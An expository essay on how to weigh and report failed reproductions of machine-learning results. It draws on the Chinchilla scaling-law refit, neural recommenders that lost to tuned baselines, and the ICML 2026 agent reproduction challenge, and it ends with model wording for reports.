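Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a published claim. She thinks a rebuild would fail 50% of the time if the claim were true, because of gaps in the description and bugs in the rebuild, and 95% of the time if it were false. The overall chance of failure is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.59. After one failure, her confidence should fall to 0.40/0.59, or about 68%, so she should still think the claim is probably true.

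Now suppose the rebuilders reproduce a known baseline, test each component and get answers from the original authors. If these checks cut the chance of failing when the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.10, the same calculation puts the probability that the claim is true after a failed rebuild at 0.08/0.27, or about 0.30. An identical failed result is stronger evidence against the claim after these checks because they have ruled out most of the other explanations.

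The reader's starting confidence matters too:

| Confidence before | After a failure with few checks | After a failure with good checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

All these probabilities are illustrative, but a 50% chance of failing to reproduce a true claim is plausible. Raff failed to reproduce 36% of the papers he tried, and he rarely suspected that a result was false. Gundersen's team failed to reproduce two thirds of the papers that came without code.

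A successful rebuild would raise her confidence from 0.80 to about 0.98 with few checks and about 0.99 with good ones. A false claim has only a 5% chance of passing in this example, so a pass is strong evidence, provided the team did not tune its system to the published score.

Several weak failures can together lower confidence substantially. Starting from 0.80, two failures with few checks lower confidence to 0.53, three to 0.37 and four to 0.23. One careful rebuild that fails lowers it more than three of these but less than four. In Earp and Trafimow's example, a devoted supporter thinks a finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. After ten failures of varying quality, the supporter should think it nearly twice as likely to be false as true.

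This arithmetic treats the failures as independent. If four teams all work from the chemical-name papers and none knows to join split names, the last three failures add almost nothing. One rebuild and one rerun of the original code would be better evidence than four such rebuilds.

The reader also needs a separate probability for each claim, such as the claim that the original program found 420 names or that combining the scores helps in general.

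### A wrong analysis and a sound recommendation

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a language model larger and training it on more text. From more than 400 training runs, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so a model with twice as many weights should get twice as many tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight.

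They reached this conclusion in three ways. In the third, they fitted a formula to the results of the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly more weights and more text reduce the rest of the error.

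Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat this third estimate. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a graph, using each point's position and colour. They set aside five unusual points and fitted the same formula to the rest:

| Quantity | Published fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| α, for weights | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β, for training text | 0.285 | 0.366 |
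| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

The best model size is proportional to the computing budget raised to the power a. With the published value of 0.454, if the budget grows 100 times larger, the best model has 8 times as many weights and is trained on 12 times as many tokens. With 0.513, it has about 11 times as many weights and is trained on 9 times as many tokens, so the two grow almost equally.

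The published fit was also suspect because it disagreed with Hoffmann's first two methods and with how his team had trained Chinchilla. Another sign of trouble was its confidence interval for a, which was only 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500.

At this point they could show that something was wrong with the published estimate, but not why. Their own data could also have been at fault, since the graph's colours gave each error only to within about 0.01. In Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blogger who extracted the points again reported mistakes in their extraction.

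One of the original paper's lead authors settled the main question by explaining that the team's program had averaged the errors of the fit over the training runs instead of adding them up. The average was hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the program stopped before it had found the best values. The early stop also explained the narrow intervals, because the values hardly moved from their starting points when the team repeated the fit on resampled data.

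Besiroglu and colleagues also found a simpler problem. The original paper rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone raises the predicted contribution of limited data by about 13%, and it accounted for most of the poor fit to the recovered points. The early stop still had more effect on the recommended number of tokens per weight, because the 70-token figure comes from the unrounded values.

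This is unusually good evidence that a published analysis was wrong. It includes an independent refit, contradictions within the original paper, an identified fault, and confirmation from the people who made the error. But it doesn't count against the recommendation to grow models and data together, because the corrected estimate agrees with that recommendation and the faulty one contradicted it.

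Other researchers have since supported Chinchilla's recommendation with different methods. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used two datasets to reproduce an earlier scaling result by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which had led to very different advice. After correcting three problems in the procedure, they got excellent agreement with Chinchilla. The best ratio of training tokens to weights is less certain. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

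### Recommenders that lost to simpler methods

Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach made a stronger kind of negative claim in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019). They examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and asked whether these beat simple, long-known methods. One such method recommends what users with similar tastes liked, and another recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen.

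The researchers ran the original code, changing it only so that all the methods were evaluated the same way. For the neural methods, they kept the published settings, which the inventors had presumably chosen to do well on the same data. For the simple methods, they searched for good settings automatically. Using the original code and settings ruled out most of the usual explanations for a failed rebuild, including a misread formula or a missing component.

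"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) reports that only seven of 18 neural recommendation methods could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simplest methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. An extended study published in 2021 reproduced 12 neural methods and found that simpler ones could outperform 11 of them.

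One case also revealed a problem with the original data. A method called SpectralCF did well on the training and test split of film ratings published with it, but the popularity of the films in the test set was very different from what a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random split, its advantage disappeared.

These results support the claim that the reproduced methods had no reliable advantage over tuned simple ones on the datasets and accuracy measures tested. They provide much less evidence about the 11 methods the team couldn't reproduce in 2019, for which it could report only that the available materials weren't enough. The results also don't show that neural networks are unsuitable for recommendation, since a later network, or one with much more data, might do better.

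The finding depended on rerunning the baselines. If the team had copied the baseline scores from the original papers, the neural methods would have kept their lead.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues spent a long time on a few methods. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, tried to cover a whole conference. They invited people to use AI coding agents to check papers accepted at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The event ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

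Participants recorded their work in public logbooks, one page per claim. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict, and Hugging Face (2026) awarded points as follows:

- Verified: 2 points for fully reproducing the claim.
- Falsified: 2 points for fully refuting it.
- Toy: 1 point for a test at reduced scale or scope.
- Inconclusive: no points.

Giving equal points for confirming and refuting a claim is sensible because the scoring then gives participants no reason to prefer either outcome. But participants still had a reason to avoid an inconclusive verdict, even when it was correct. Hugging Face also offered a prize for the best falsification and checked the winners itself.

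In the organisers' report, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face writes that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

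The organisers rechecked some of the reported falsifications and confirmed several problems, including a faulty theorem about robustness, a training formula that differed between a paper and its code, and scores distorted by filler tokens. Some of the original authors also confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. Other falsifications were wrong. Abid concludes that agents can help check the growing number of publications, but that people still have to look for faulty assumptions and interpret the results.

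The judge sometimes gave the same claim opposite verdicts in different logbooks. ProCreations, who came second on the points table, had 267 claims marked as falsified. A commenter on the participant's announcement compared the logbooks and found that the judge had marked 142 of those claims as verified in another participant's logbook. Across the whole challenge, the commenter counted 405 claims with both verdicts, in 240 papers.

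One conflict was over a mathematical result for values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 60 cases at 2/3 and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, saw a failure at 0.66, and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. The commenter noted that the verdict therefore describes the logbook rather than the paper.

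The two logbooks reach opposite verdicts, but they do not deserve equal weight. The published claim was that the result holds over the whole range, so one genuine counterexample refutes it, however many other values work.

Press coverage of a separate audit shows how easily a weak claim becomes a strong one. SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to check the 168 ICML 2026 papers chosen for talks. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI finished checking 105 of them. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers and more than 80% in only eight.

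Another Chinese journalist, 程 (2026), wrote in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 58 of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims could no longer be reproduced. But 58 is just the 92 papers minus the 34 above the 40% mark, so SAI may have reproduced a third of the claims in some of the 58.

程 adds that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud and lists some of the causes. Some releases lacked important files or relied on software that no longer worked. Four papers used models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments and the right verdict is "inconclusive". Another paper reports training only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the released model had 6.31% trained, which is specific evidence of a discrepancy between the paper and the release. Readers can learn very little about how many results are false from a single total that combines these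 cases.

### Why a small test can't refute a large claim

Cost explains many of the toy verdicts. 机器之心 reports that fully reproducing one of the papers SAI examined costs a median of about $8,900, and that 17 of them cost more than $100,000 each. Few volunteers can pay that much, so they run smaller experiments.

A small experiment can also fail because the effect appears only at full scale. The rebuilt Titans, for example, read at most 512 tokens, while its designers claimed an advantage on texts of up to 16,000. In Duhem's terms, a small test adds the assumption that the result doesn't depend on size, which is often the most doubtful assumption in the test.

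Small experiments can mislead, as a well-known case in scaling research shows. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with the computing budget to the power of 0.73, while the later Chinchilla study found 0.50. For 100 times the computing, that means 29 times as many weights instead of 10. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the difference to Kaplan's team using small models and leaving out the weights that represent individual tokens.

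These two features make each other worse. A small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 6 layers, each 512 numbers wide, has about 26 million token weights and 19 million other weights, so leaving out the token weights omits more than half the total. In a very large model, token weights are well under 1% of the total. A rule that works for small models when token weights are left out therefore becomes less accurate as models grow.

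Small tests are also noisy. Suppose a new method solves 60% of problems and an old one 50%, and a volunteer tries each on five problems. If the outcomes are independent, the new method will tie or lose about half the time. If the methods were equally good, it would tie or lose 62% of the time. Because these chances are similar, a reader who was 80% confident that the new method is better should still be 76% confident after it ties or loses.

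A logbook by jighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to test a claim about language models that can write the parts of an answer in any order. According to the paper, these models can also solve most of the problems they solve this way when writing from start to finish. The participant gave five maths problems to a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got four right, and called this consistent with the claim at toy scale. But the test did not compare the two ways of writing, so it is no evidence for or against the claim, and a larger version would have had the same flaw.

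In another logbook, jighomena marked claims as inconclusive, writing that they could be neither verified nor falsified because the available service did not allow training. That wording is right for experiments nobody ran, but one of the claims was a theorem, and a participant could have checked its proof without training anything.

The challenge rules allowed one kind of substitution without a toy label. If the language model was not the paper's own contribution, participants could use a similar open model and still count the test as a full reproduction. This is reasonable when the test succeeds, because a result that holds with a second model is more general. When the test fails, the new model is one more possible cause, so the participant should report that the result did not appear with that model and leave open whether the original result holds.

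Small tests can refute some claims. A single counterexample refutes a theorem, whatever the size of the computer that found it. Arithmetic can be checked from a paper's published numbers alone, as *Falsification logbook*, in procreations, did for six statements about a test of reasoning in language models. According to one statement, scores fell by 45% between two levels of difficulty, but the paper's data gave a fall of 35%. If the logbook is right, the published percentage is wrong, but the main finding stands because scores still fall as the problems get harder.

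Small tests can also produce false successes. Abid describes claims that held in short experiments but failed in longer ones, so participants who stopped early had wrongly verified them.

### What to report

A report on a failed rebuild should give readers enough to judge which of the five claims the evidence supports. It should include at least the following:

- **Positive control.** State which known result the setup reproduced and how closely. If it reproduced none, a reader can't separate a fault in the method from a fault in the setup.
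- **Assumption log.** Publish all of it, including routine settings and choices that later turned out not to matter. For a system that finds things, add where the missing items were lost.
- **Range tried.** List every version and its score, and say which versions the team chose before seeing any results. "We tried several settings" is not enough.
- **Compute.** Compare the size of the test with the original. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the agents in the challenge, asked for a table that sets the scope, hardware, time, cost and outcome of the attempt beside those of a full replication. It also told participants to explain what had prevented a full-scale test.
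- **Author response.** Give the questions, the dates and the answers, and say what changed as a result. If the authors did not reply, say so without treating their silence as an admission.

Earp and Trafimow warn that a replication could be less independent if the original authors are too involved. A good compromise is to let the original authors correct the description of the system and comment on the finished report, while the rebuilders run the test and draw the conclusions.

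Anyone who claims that a published number is wrong should show exactly where the error occurs, as Iversen and colleagues did in their code audit. A statement such as "we found problems in the code" gives the original authors nothing specific to answer.

Researchers should publish even the weakest of the five claims, because estimates of how often rebuilds fail depend on reports of ordinary failures. One place to publish them is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026), which is now an official track of the NeurIPS conference and accepted 16 papers this year.

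The wording should match the evidence. For the chemical-name system, suitable sentences might be:

| Claim | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Number not reached | "Our first rebuild found 260 of the 500 names. The published count is 420, and our target was at least 400. We have not identified the cause." |
| Papers not enough | "The papers give two formulas and no threshold. Six versions that fit them found between 330 and 455 names." |
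| Fails under most readings | "We chose two formulas and three thresholds in advance. Four of the six versions had a lower F1 than the dictionary program. We did not test other thresholds." |
| Published number wrong | "The original output lists 35 names twice. Without the repeats, the count is 385, not 420. The authors have confirmed this." |
| No advantage under stated conditions | "We ran the authors' code on these patents and tuned both programs equally. Over ten runs, the combined scores changed F1 by −0.01 compared with the dictionary (95% interval −0.03 to 0.01). We did not test other kinds of text." |

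The repeated names and the ten runs are invented to show the wording, and the team has found no such results. Its evidence about the method even suggests the opposite, since the product beats the dictionary program when the threshold is well chosen.

The sentence about missing the number is also out of date. With the split names joined and a threshold of 0.5, the rebuild finds 430 names and also meets the match target for precision. The team should report this match together with the earlier miss and the two changes it made in between. Otherwise, readers would not learn that the papers left out the threshold and the step that joins the names.
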